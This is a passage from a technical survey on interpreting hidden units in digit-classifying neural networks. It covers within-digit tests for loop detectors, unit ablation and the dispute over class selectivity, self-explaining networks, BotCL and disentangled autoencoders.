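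Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that correspond to classes because they reasoned that a network is likely to encode them. That choice makes sense for comparing two explanation methods, which was their purpose, but it means the results can't show whether the network detects loops. The same limit applies when they use these labels to interpret the concepts of a self-explaining network, which is trained to produce a small set of its own concepts.

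The labels also overlap heavily. "Vertical line" covers exactly the digits that "curvature" leaves out, so a unit that responds to straight digits matches "vertical line" and the absence of "curvature" equally well. "Loop" and "curvature" differ only for the 3 and the 5, so it is unsurprising that the pixels important for these two labels were similar, with a correlation of 0.71.

The permutation test shuffles the labels of individual images, which breaks the labels' link to both shapes and digits, so it can't detect the confound. A better control keeps each digit's images together and assigns "loop" to five of the ten digits at random, which can be done in 252 ways. If a layer recovers most of these arbitrary groups as well as it recovers the real one, the result shows only that the layer identifies digits. A layer could still recover the real group better because 0, 6, 8 and 9 share many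 pixels, so this control is weaker than a comparison within one class.

### Testing within one digit

The within-class test compares images of the same digit that differ in one shape. A loop detector fires more often on looped 2s than on plain 2s, while a unit that recognises only whole 2s fires equally often on both. Nobody seems to have published such a test for individual units in a digit classifier. However, Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide network separated looped 2s, closed 4s and crossed 7s from other images of the same digits, so at least one layer contained information about these shapes.

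| Digit | Images with the shape | Images without it | How to label them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | loop at the foot | plain angle at the foot | hole program, then a check by eye |
| 4 | closed top | open top | hole program, then a check by eye |
| 7 | crossbar | no crossbar | by eye, since a crossbar makes no hole |
| 3 | closed curl | open curves | hole program, probably too few closed |
| 8 | closed loops | no closed loop | hole program, probably too few open |

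The other digits are less useful in a test for loops, because almost every 0, 6 and 9 has a hole and 1s and 5s almost never do. A researcher could still use them to compare steep with slanted images, or thin strokes with thick ones.

1. **Label the images.** Two people label the images for style without seeing any activations, and set aside those they disagree about. The check by eye is needed because thick ink can fill in the loop of a 2, and a gap one pixel wide can open the top of a 4.

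2. **Choose candidates.** On the training images, find the unit that best separates the two styles of each digit, and choose its threshold. The training set has about 6,000 images of each digit, so even a rare style should have some examples.

3. **Score them on the test images.** For the 2, the score is the share of looped 2s on which the unit fires minus the share of plain 2s on which it fires. Repeat this for the 4 and the 7.

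4. **Correct for the number of tests.** Testing 16 units on three digits means 48 comparisons, so a simple correction divides the usual 0.05 significance level by 48. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with 100 test images of each style, the firing rates must then differ by about 0.29. With 2,048 units, they must differ by about 0.37. If the researcher tests only the three candidates chosen on the training images, 0.23 is enough.

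The number of images in the rarer style limits how small a difference the test can detect. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, but crossed 7s may be scarce because its writers were American. With 25 crossed 7s, several hundred plain ones and 48 comparisons, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.42.

Dividing the significance level is too strict when several units are near-copies. The researcher can instead shuffle the style labels within each digit, score every unit on every comparison, and record the highest score. After a thousand shuffles, a score from the real labels counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these highest scores. The researcher should also test as many random directions from the layer as there are units, to check whether individual units match the styles any better.

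A unit can pass the test on one digit without being a loop detector. Looped 2s probably have longer strokes than plain ones, and people who write them may also slant their digits more. *Morpho-MNIST*'s measurements let a researcher compare looped and plain 2s of similar length, thickness and slant. The unit might instead respond to the whole outline of a looped 2. It would then fail on the 4s, whereas a general loop detector would pass on both digits and respond similarly to crossed and plain 7s.

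A unit that fails on one digit may still detect loops. If it detects them only in the upper half of the image, it would pass on the 4s and fail on the 2s, whose loop is at the bottom.

### Drawn shapes on a blank field

With drawn shapes, a researcher can vary one property at a time, such as the size of a circle, and make as many images as needed. The labels don't come from digits, but the confound can remain because some of the shapes look like digits. A circle with a radius of 10 pixels is as tall as an MNIST digit and looks like a 0, and an upright line looks like a 1. A unit that recognises whole 0s could therefore fire on many of the circles.

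Rotating a drawn line helps show whether a unit detects lines or 1s, since few 1s are horizontal, but rotating a circle barely changes it. Small circles are a better test because they look more like the loop of a 6 or a 9 than a complete 0. Researchers should report which digit the network predicts for each drawing, and check whether the unit still responds to circles that the network doesn't classify as 0s.

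Testing a unit with a single stroke on a blank background can miss a real stroke detector. The unit's weights and bias were learned from whole digits, so a short line alone may not provide enough input to make it fire, even if it responds strongly to that line within a 4. Measuring the unit's value before the ReLU or sigmoid avoids the threshold, but the rest of the digit is still missing.

The background can also make a unit look like a detector when it isn't one. Many digit units have negative weights on some pixels, and ink there keeps them inactive. A fragment on a blank background lacks that ink, so it may activate a unit that it never activates as part of a digit. Dankworth and colleagues mix some of the original task images into their concept sets to reduce this mismatch, which probably makes the classifiers more relevant to real digits but also brings back some class information.

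We think the within-class test deserves more weight when it disagrees with results from drawn shapes, because it uses the kind of images the network was trained on. Drawn shapes are more useful for finding candidates and for measuring how a unit's response changes with size or angle.

Researchers can test whether a unit detects loops by editing real digits. They can take an open 4, add a few pixels to close its top, and compare the unit's activation before and after. The writer's slant and pen thickness stay the same, so each image serves as its own control. The added ink could change the activation even if the loop doesn't matter, so a second edit should add the same amount of ink nearby without closing the gap. A loop detector should respond much more to the first edit than to the second.

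## Removing units, and training with more or less class selectivity

Closing the top of an open 4 can show that a unit responds to loops, but the network may not use that unit to recognise digits. To find out, researchers switch the unit off (ablation) and count how many more images the network gets wrong.

### Switching units off

In single ablation, a researcher removes one unit, measures accuracy on the test images, and puts the unit back before removing another. In cumulative ablation, removed units stay out, which gives a curve of accuracy against the number of units removed. For digits, the curve ends at about 10%, because a network with a whole layer switched off gives the same answer for every image.

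The next layer still needs a number from the missing unit. The usual choices are zero and the unit's mean activation over the training images. As Amjad and colleagues point out, using the mean is equivalent to deleting the unit and adjusting the biases of the next layer:

$$b_k' = b_k + w_{jk}\,\bar{a}_j.$$

Here $b_k$ is the bias of unit $k$ in the next layer, $w_{jk}$ is its weight on the removed unit $j$, and $\bar{a}_j$ is the mean activation of unit $j$.

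Setting a unit to its mean and setting it to zero remove different things. Unit C, one of the invented units used earlier to compare statistics, outputs 0.6 for every 7 and 0.2 for every other image, so its mean on balanced digits is 0.24. Setting it to 0.24 removes only the difference between 7s and other digits. Setting it to zero also removes the 0.2 that the next layer received for every image, which could act as part of that layer's bias.

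This suggests that setting a unit's output to its mean should do less damage than setting it to 0, but Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One possible reason is that many ReLU units output 0 for most images and may hardly ever output their mean. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce the finding consistently on digits. Setting the output to 0 did less damage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. In networks trained without dropout, using the mean was sometimes better, mostly in the first hidden layer.

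Some researchers remove a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero instead of its output. The result is the same for a plain ReLU unit, but a sigmoid unit would output 0.5 for every image, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

### Units with spare copies

A network can lose a unit without losing accuracy and still depend on what that unit detects. Suppose two units both output 1 for every 7 and 0 for everything else, and each adds 3 to the network's total for the digit 7. On a typical 7, that total is 4 higher than the next-highest total. With one of the units removed, the total for 7 is still ahead by 1, but with both removed it is behind by 2. Testing the units by removing one at a time would therefore make each seem useless, although the network can't recognise 7s without the pair.

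Trained digit networks have this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units one at a time and in pairs from an MNIST network with two hidden layers. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals added together.

Dropout, which disables random units during training, encourages a network to store the same information in several units. The network needs only enough copies to withstand the share of units dropped in training. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, then ablated units in the trained networks. The networks kept nearly all their accuracy on the training images until the share of ablated units reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on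 the true labels.

Cumulative ablation eventually removes all the copies, so it can reveal a dependence that single ablation misses. Researchers can also choose the order of removal to test whether a statistic predicts how important a unit is. For example, they can rank the units by selectivity and remove the least selective first. If this does less damage than removing units in random order, selectivity is some guide to importance.

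### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's class selectivity index predicts how much removing the unit harms a network's performance. Their MNIST network had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They removed each unit in turn and recorded the rise in test loss, a measure of error that also reflects how confident the network is. The rank correlation between a unit's index and the effect of removing it was only 0.095, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed.

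On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Mutual information didn't predict the damage any better. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them, or synthesising images for them, could be misleading. They added that they had measured only class selectivity, and that selectivity for features might behave differently. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to units in digit classifiers that detect strokes or loops.

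Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly lower accuracy on individual classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. They used AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

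The largest of 365 losses will be fairly big by chance, especially with only 200 validation images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on random directions. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back. The worst loss on any class was usually smaller for these directions than for single units. This is better evidence that units have a special role than the rows of similar-looking digits, because random directions produced equally convincing rows. However, these networks were trained on photographs rather than digits.

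The two groups' results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but more to the worst-affected class. Selectivity statistics often fail to identify that class. When they trained a simple classifier to predict it from a unit's selectivity for every class, the prediction was right for 38% of units in networks it wasn't trained on, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

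Their objection is weaker for digits. A loss of 23 points on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, while the same loss on one of ten digits lowers it by 2.3. A researcher would notice a drop of that size in a network that is 98% accurate. A loss of 3 points on the 7s would be easier to miss, because it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that some units in digit networks mattered for most digits, others for particular digits, and some for none. Removing a unit that mattered for one digit could improve accuracy on an unrelated one. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights gave some indication of its importance, so one could estimate it without a full ablation.

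Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed many units at once from a convolutional MNIST network with 99.0% accuracy. Removing a small share of a layer's units made little difference, so they switched off a random half, 100 times for each layer. Accuracy fell most for the 7 and least for the 3. They suggest that the network uses more of its units for the 7, or that it has more spare copies of what it needs for the 3. Random removal can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show what any particular unit contributes, because each trial removes a different half.

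### Comparing units from different layers

Amjad and colleagues re-examined the dispute with fully connected networks of 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. For each combination of activation function and training method, they trained 50 networks on MNIST from different random weights and averaged the results. They set aside a fifth of the training images to compute each unit's Kullback-Leibler selectivity and its mutual information with the digit, sorting each activation into one of two bins. They then removed units cumulatively and measured accuracy on the test images.

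They first ranked the units of both hidden layers together. In ReLU networks, removing the units with the least mutual information first did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a mild penalty on large weights, but large in those trained with dropout. Mutual information therefore looked useless or even harmful as a guide to which units to remove. Ranking units by Kullback-Leibler selectivity worked slightly better than random order in these networks, but not on FashionMNIST or in sigmoid networks trained on MNIST.

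Ranking each layer separately gave a different result. In ReLU networks, removing the units with the most mutual information or selectivity generally did the most damage, and removing those with the least did little. The effect was clear in the first hidden layer on MNIST and small in the second, where many units seem redundant. Even ReLU networks had some exceptions, such as the second layer on FashionMNIST, where removing the least selective units first did more damage than removing units at random.

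A relationship that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The invented numbers below show how it could arise in a network with three units in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layer | Mutual information with the digit (bits) | Accuracy lost when the unit is removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 6 |
| First | 0.2 | 8 |
| First | 0.3 | 10 |
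| Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 2 |
| Second | 0.7 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more informative unit lowers accuracy more, and the rank correlation between informativeness and accuracy loss is 1. Over all six units, it is −0.54. The three least informative units make up the entire first layer, so removing the lower half of the combined ranking would cut the second layer off from the image.

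Similarly, in the trained networks, second-layer units had more mutual information with the digit than first-layer units, but removing them reduced accuracy less. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit. Removing units by the combined ranking therefore took out almost only first-layer units, and accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached 100.

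Amjad and colleagues say this explains the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported. It could well explain the MNIST result, which combined two ReLU layers. But it can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlations layer by layer and found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, with no relationship in later layers.

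Those CIFAR-10 networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training to a standard mean and spread. This may explain the difference, because Amjad and colleagues found no clear link between the statistics and a unit's importance in networks trained with batch normalisation, even within a layer. They found only a very weak link in sigmoid networks. The statistics are therefore a reasonable guide to importance in some ReLU networks, but not in digit networks generally.

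Rankings also fail for units that are informative only together. In the earlier example, both units or neither fire on each 4, and exactly one fires on each 9, a relationship called exclusive-or. Ranking units by mutual information would put both first in line for removal, but ablation shows that the network needs them. With the first unit fixed at zero, the network misreads the 4s that turn on both units and the 9s that turn on only the first, so its accuracy on these two digits falls from 100% to 50%. Such a pair would have to come before the last hidden layer, because the output layer only adds up weighted activations and can't compute an exclusive-or of two units by itself.

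### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit in place. As Leavitt and Morcos argue, it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all, since a network trained differently might have managed without them. In 2020 they therefore changed the training itself. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and they added a term for class selectivity:

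$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. With $\alpha = -1$, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 0.70 instead of 1. The average excludes the output layer, since its units have to be selective for classes.

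They trained three convolutional networks, with 20 runs for each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the effect of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Mean index without the new term | Mean index with the penalty | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
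| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value of $\alpha$ tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, the reward also produced many dead units, which never fire, but accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos changed the activation function to prevent dead units.

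A network might lower its index just by adding a constant to each unit's activations, which doesn't change which images excite the unit most. But this doesn't seem to explain the results, because purity over those images also fell.

The network might also move the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity index. The highest index they could find also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some of the class information removed from individual units near the output may therefore still have been available in combinations of units.

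The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it was applied to. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Reducing it in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and lowered ResNet20's. Selective units therefore seem less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

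We think these experiments are stronger evidence than single ablations that a network can classify images well without highly class-selective units. They don't show that it can do so without units that detect visual concepts. A loop detector is less class-selective than a detector for one digit, so penalising class selectivity might even make loop detectors more likely to form. None of the three networks was trained on digits. Repeating the training on MNIST would be more informative if researchers also measured how well the units separate looped 2s from plain ones.

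These results date from 2018 to 2020. The 2025 experiment in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* changed 20 units at a time, which reduces the problem of redundant units but doesn't show which of the 20 mattered. In September 2026, Yerrapati and colleagues used outgoing weights to link units to digits. Removing units could also test those links.

### A table of units against digits

A table with one row per removed unit and one column per digit is the most useful way to report ablations on digits. Each entry is the change in the percentage of that digit's test images that the network classifies correctly. The example below uses invented numbers for a test set with the same number of images of each digit.

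| Removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | −6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −2.0 |
| Unit Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Unit R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 | −0.2 |
| Unit S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Unit T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
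| Units S and T | 0 | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 |

Removing Unit P has the same overall effect as removing Unit Q, but P matters for several digits and Q only for the 7. Removing Unit R makes the network answer "9" more often when it has to choose between 4 and 9, so gains on 9s hide most of the losses on 4s. Removing Unit S or Unit T alone makes no apparent difference, but removing both does. Testing every pair in a large layer is impractical, but a researcher can start with pairs whose activations are strongly correlated.

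Meyes and colleagues reduce each row to one number, which they call ablation effect selectivity. It has the same form as the class selectivity index, with changes in accuracy in place of mean activations:

$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}}.$$

If we count losses as positive, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any digit and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average loss on the other nine. Unit P scores 0.59 and Unit Q scores 1. A unit would also score 1 if removing it made the network misclassify one more 7 and changed nothing else, because the formula ignores the size of the effect. Unit R scores 1.18 because the gain on 9s makes the denominator smaller than the numerator. Meyes and colleagues rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, but the full row is easier to interpret.

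With about 1,000 test images per digit, one changed prediction can move an entry in the table by about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher should therefore report how many predictions became wrong and how many became right, and should remove random directions from the same layer for comparison. Averaging the table over several training runs wouldn't work, because the seventh unit in one network doesn't generally correspond to the seventh unit in another. Reporting the average change in the margin (the correct digit's total minus the highest other total) also helps, because removing Unit S would lower the margin without changing any prediction.

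Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures of what excites a unit encourage people to assume that the unit is responsible for a well-defined part of the task. Ablation tests that assumption. If removing Unit P lowers accuracy on 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and removing random directions doesn't, the intact network uses P for those digits. This result doesn't show what P responds to, because P could be detecting loops, the four whole digits, or a patch of ink they tend to share.

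Splitting the results for a digit by shape can help show whether the network uses a unit to detect that shape. If the network uses P as a loop detector, removing P should affect looped 2s more than plain 2s. Removal could improve recognition of looped 2s, because a loop may count as evidence for a 6 or an 8 and against a 2. Comparing closed and open 4s would provide a second test. A difference on both digits would link the network's use of P to loops, provided that the images with and without loops were similar in thickness, slant and stroke length.

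## Networks trained to have few and distinct concepts

Leavitt and Morcos changed how class-selective a network's units became. Other researchers have tried to train networks whose units people can interpret, for example by limiting how many units are active at once or by penalising units that resemble each other. Some of these constraints produce units that look like strokes, but showing that the units respond to the strokes people see in them is harder.

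### Constraints that produce strokes

Suppose a network has to redraw each image as a weighted sum of pictures, with one picture per hidden unit:

$$\hat{x} = h_1w_1 + h_2w_2 + \cdots + h_kw_k.$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_j$ is its picture. If these numbers can be negative, the network can draw a 3 by starting with an 8 and subtracting the left side. If they can't, nothing can erase ink, so a picture of an 8 is useless for drawing a 3, but a picture of the curves on the right would help with both digits. Lee and Seung (1999) showed this effect in *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, where pictures learned from photographs of faces resembled eyes, noses and mouths.

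Non-negativity doesn't guarantee that units learn parts of digits, because a network with enough units could store a whole digit in each one. The result also depends on how many units are active on each image. If only one can be active, its picture has to be the whole digit, while if nearly all are active, each can contribute a faint smear with no recognisable shape. Units are most likely to learn strokes when each image activates more than one or two of them but still only a small share.

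In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2017) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on MNIST. This kind of network has a layer of pixels and a layer of hidden units, and it learns from unlabelled images which pixel patterns are likely. The hidden units' weights came to resemble small strokes, and each unit responded to its stroke in only one place in the image. Each digit strongly activated about 20 units, and different digits combined the same strokes in different ways. This required sparse weights, among other conditions.

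In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) changed a network's activation function so that its hidden units' weights resembled whole digits instead of parts. Each unit raises its total input, if positive, to a power. If two units have totals of 9 and 6 on an image, the first is 1.5 times as active as the second at power 1, which is the ordinary ReLU. At power 19, it is about 2,200 times as active, so the best-matching unit determines the answer almost alone. As the power increased, fewer units contributed to each decision, and their weights went from resembling features that several digits share to resembling whole digits. Test error stayed below 2% throughout.

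The training task may matter too. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained the same small encoder, with four output units, on several MNIST tasks and drew saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the encoder's output. An encoder trained to remove noise from digits seemed to focus on small connected patches, while one trained to classify digits seemed to focus on a few isolated pixels. That would fit the idea that encoders focus more on strokes when trained to redraw an image than when trained to classify it. But this impression comes from a few example images, and the classifier's maps were about as similar to the other encoders' maps (correlations of 0.32 to 0.44) as those were to each other (0.31 to 0.39).

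### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a classifier whose every prediction comes with a short list of concepts. The network's total for a digit is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of concept $i$ on image $x$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its relevance, meaning how strongly it counts for or against that digit. If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and a relevance of 5 for the digit 7, it adds 4 to the total for 7. One network computes the activations and another computes the relevances. Both take the image as input, so the same concept can count for a 7 in one image and against it in another.

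Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the image (fidelity), that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe each image (diversity), and that people can immediately understand each concept (grounding).

Training enforces these demands to different degrees. For fidelity, a decoder has to redraw the image from the concept activations. For diversity, training encourages sparse activations, but sparsity doesn't rule out duplicates. Under a penalty on the sum of activations, two identical concepts with activations of 0.3 add as much to the penalty as one with 0.6, and the decoder can redraw the image equally well from either. Training doesn't enforce grounding. Instead, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the images that activate each concept most and leave the reader to see what those images share.

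The training loss is

$$L_y + \lambda L_\theta + \xi L_h, \qquad L_\theta = \left\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\mathsf T} J^h_x(x)\right\|.$$

$L_y$ is the classification error, $L_h$ is the error in redrawing the image, and $\lambda$ and $\xi$ weight the penalties. In $L_\theta$, the gradient $\nabla_x f$ measures how the output changes when the pixels change slightly, and $J^h_x$ measures how the concepts change. The penalty is small if slight changes to the image affect the output through the concepts while the relevances stay nearly constant.

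Without this penalty, the relevance network could classify the digits by itself. If every concept had an activation of 1 on every image, the formula would reduce to a sum of relevances. The penalty discourages this because constant concepts have a $J^h_x$ of zero. $L_\theta$ then becomes the size of $\nabla_x f$, so training pushes the network towards an output that doesn't depend on the image. The requirement to redraw the image also discourages constant concepts.

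Making the relevances stable lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly. The networks reached 99.11% with $\lambda = 0$ and 98.7% with $\lambda = 1$, the strongest penalty tried. The network whose concepts were published reached 99.03%.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe two of the concepts. One seems to correspond to diagonal strokes, which appear mostly in 7s, and the other mainly to stylised 2s. The first might instead be a detector for 7s that also fires on some similar digits. The second sounds more like one way of writing a whole digit than a part of one. Both descriptions come from looking at the images that activate each concept most, without raters or a comparison with random directions.

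They also remove a concept by setting its relevance to zero, and compare the drop in the predicted probability with the concept's relevance before removal. This ablation is cleaner than one in an ordinary network because it only removes one term from a sum.

### Five concepts compared with shape labels

In their work on labelled shapes, Crabbé and van der Schaar followed the same procedure to train a self-explaining network with five concepts. They compared the concepts with their labels for loops, lines and curvature, which they had assigned to whole digit classes. For each test image and shape, they calculated how much closer the image's activations were to those of images with the shape than to those of images without it. They then correlated this number with the relevance of each concept.

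| Concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar match Concept 2 with vertical lines, Concept 3 with horizontal lines and Concept 5 with loops. They say their labels don't cover Concepts 1 and 4 well. The matches are better evidence than a caption on ten images, because the researchers defined the shapes independently of the network's concepts. But the matches are loose, since a correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half the variation and one of 0.57 for about a third.

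The names in the table are also less certain than they appear. Concept 2 fits "no curvature" almost as well as "vertical line", which is expected because the labels "curvature" and "vertical line" are exact opposites. Concept 5 is more strongly linked to the absence of horizontal lines than to loops.

The correlations are for relevance, which measures how much a concept would count if it were present. A concept with high relevance on every 1 could still have an activation of zero there and contribute nothing. To find out whether Concept 2 responds to vertical lines, one would have to correlate its activation with the label.

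Another problem is that the labels don't vary within a digit. In the worst case, the relevances and the shape scores would also depend only on the digit, and each correlation would rest on ten pairs of values instead of thousands of images. With ten pairs of unrelated values, a correlation reaches 0.63 about one time in 20 and 0.71 about one time in 50, so one or two that high among the table's 20 correlations wouldn't be surprising. The real scores also vary within each digit, so the evidence is probably stronger than in this worst case, but the table doesn't show by how much.

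We know of no replication of this comparison. It covers one trained network, and another training run could produce different concepts, so two unmatched concepts out of five may not be typical. Other researchers have reproduced the accuracy. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* reports 98.5% for a self-explaining network on MNIST.

### Concepts as the only input to the classifier

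The same 2023 paper introduces the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL). Its classifier receives only the concept activations and multiplies them by weights that are the same for every image. BotCL has no second network that could classify the image without using the concepts.

On MNIST, BotCL learns 20 concepts. For each one, it computes an attention map that shows where in the image the concept appears, then adds up the map to get an activation between 0 and 1. Training pushes activations towards 0 or 1, so that a concept is either absent or present. A consistency penalty encourages each concept to pick out similar features in different images. A distinctiveness penalty encourages different concepts to pick out different features:

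$$l_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(\bar{v}_i, \bar{v}_j).$$

Here $\bar{v}_i$ summarises the network's internal features where concept $i$ is present, and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Both penalties are computed from the network's internal features, so two concepts can count as distinct because of differences that nobody would notice, and a concept can count as consistent even if its images look unrelated.

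BotCL also has to redraw the digit from its 20 activations. It reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary LeNet. An alternative version, which gives images of the same class similar concepts instead of redrawing them, reached 98.0%. On a set of synthetic shapes, the redrawing version reached only 78.5%, while the alternative reached 99.8%. According to the paper, this is because redrawing works only when parts have fairly fixed positions, as in MNIST, where a 7 nearly always has its sharp angle at the top right. BotCL's digit concepts may therefore be tied to positions as well as shapes.

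The paper acknowledges that some concepts are "incompatible with human intuition" but suggests that people can still interpret them. For example, it says that one concept active on the 7 may mark the absence of the stroke that would complete a circle. When the researchers set this concept to zero, the redrawn 7 gained a circle and looked more like a 9. The interpretation is plausible, but allowing a concept to stand for either a shape or its absence makes matches much easier to find, because almost any region of a digit can then be described in some way.

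When the concept interpreted as the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke was set to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0 instead of a 9. This is only weak evidence for that interpretation, because no other concept among the five most common distinguished the two digits. Without it, the decoder receives nearly the same activations as for a 0, so it should draw a 0 whatever the concept responds to. A better test would erase the lower end of the stroke from real 9s and see whether the activation falls.

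### How different the units are from each other

BotCL's distinctiveness penalty measures between-unit diversity, which is how much the units of one layer differ from each other. This is separate from class diversity. Ten copies of a unit that fires on every 0, 6, 8 and 9 have no between-unit diversity, though each has a class entropy of 2 bits. Ten perfect detectors, one for each digit, all differ from each other even though each has a class entropy of 0.

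Between-unit diversity can also be measured with saliency maps. Let $a_p(i, x)$ be the importance of pixel $p$ of image $x$ for unit $i$. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the correlation between two units' maps,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{cov}\left[a_p(i,x),\,a_p(j,x)\right]}{\sigma\left[a_p(i,x)\right]\,\sigma\left[a_p(j,x)\right]},$$

where the covariance and the standard deviations $\sigma$ are over random test images and random pixels. They average it over all pairs of the $d$ units:

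$$r = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}.$$

A high $r$ means that the units tend to rely on the same pixels. A low $r$ is harder to interpret, because positive and negative correlations cancel out. For example, if three units have pairwise correlations of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, the average is 0 even though every pair is related.

The maps cannot show whether a unit uses the black background of a digit image. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure importance relative to a black image, which gives every black pixel an importance of zero. A unit that detects loops probably depends on the empty space inside the loop as well as the ink around it, but its map would show only the ink.

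### Disentangled autoencoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar used this statistic to study disentangled autoencoders, which aim to give each unit its own factor of variation, such as the size or position of a shape. These are variational autoencoders: the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each unit, and the decoder redraws the image from values drawn at random from that range. In the version called β-VAE, training maximises

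$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid h)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(h \mid x)\,\|\,p(h)\right].$$

The first term rewards redrawing the image accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of unit values for an image, $q(h \mid x)$, moves further from a fixed distribution $p(h)$ in which the units are independent. A larger $\beta$ increases the pressure on the units to disentangle.

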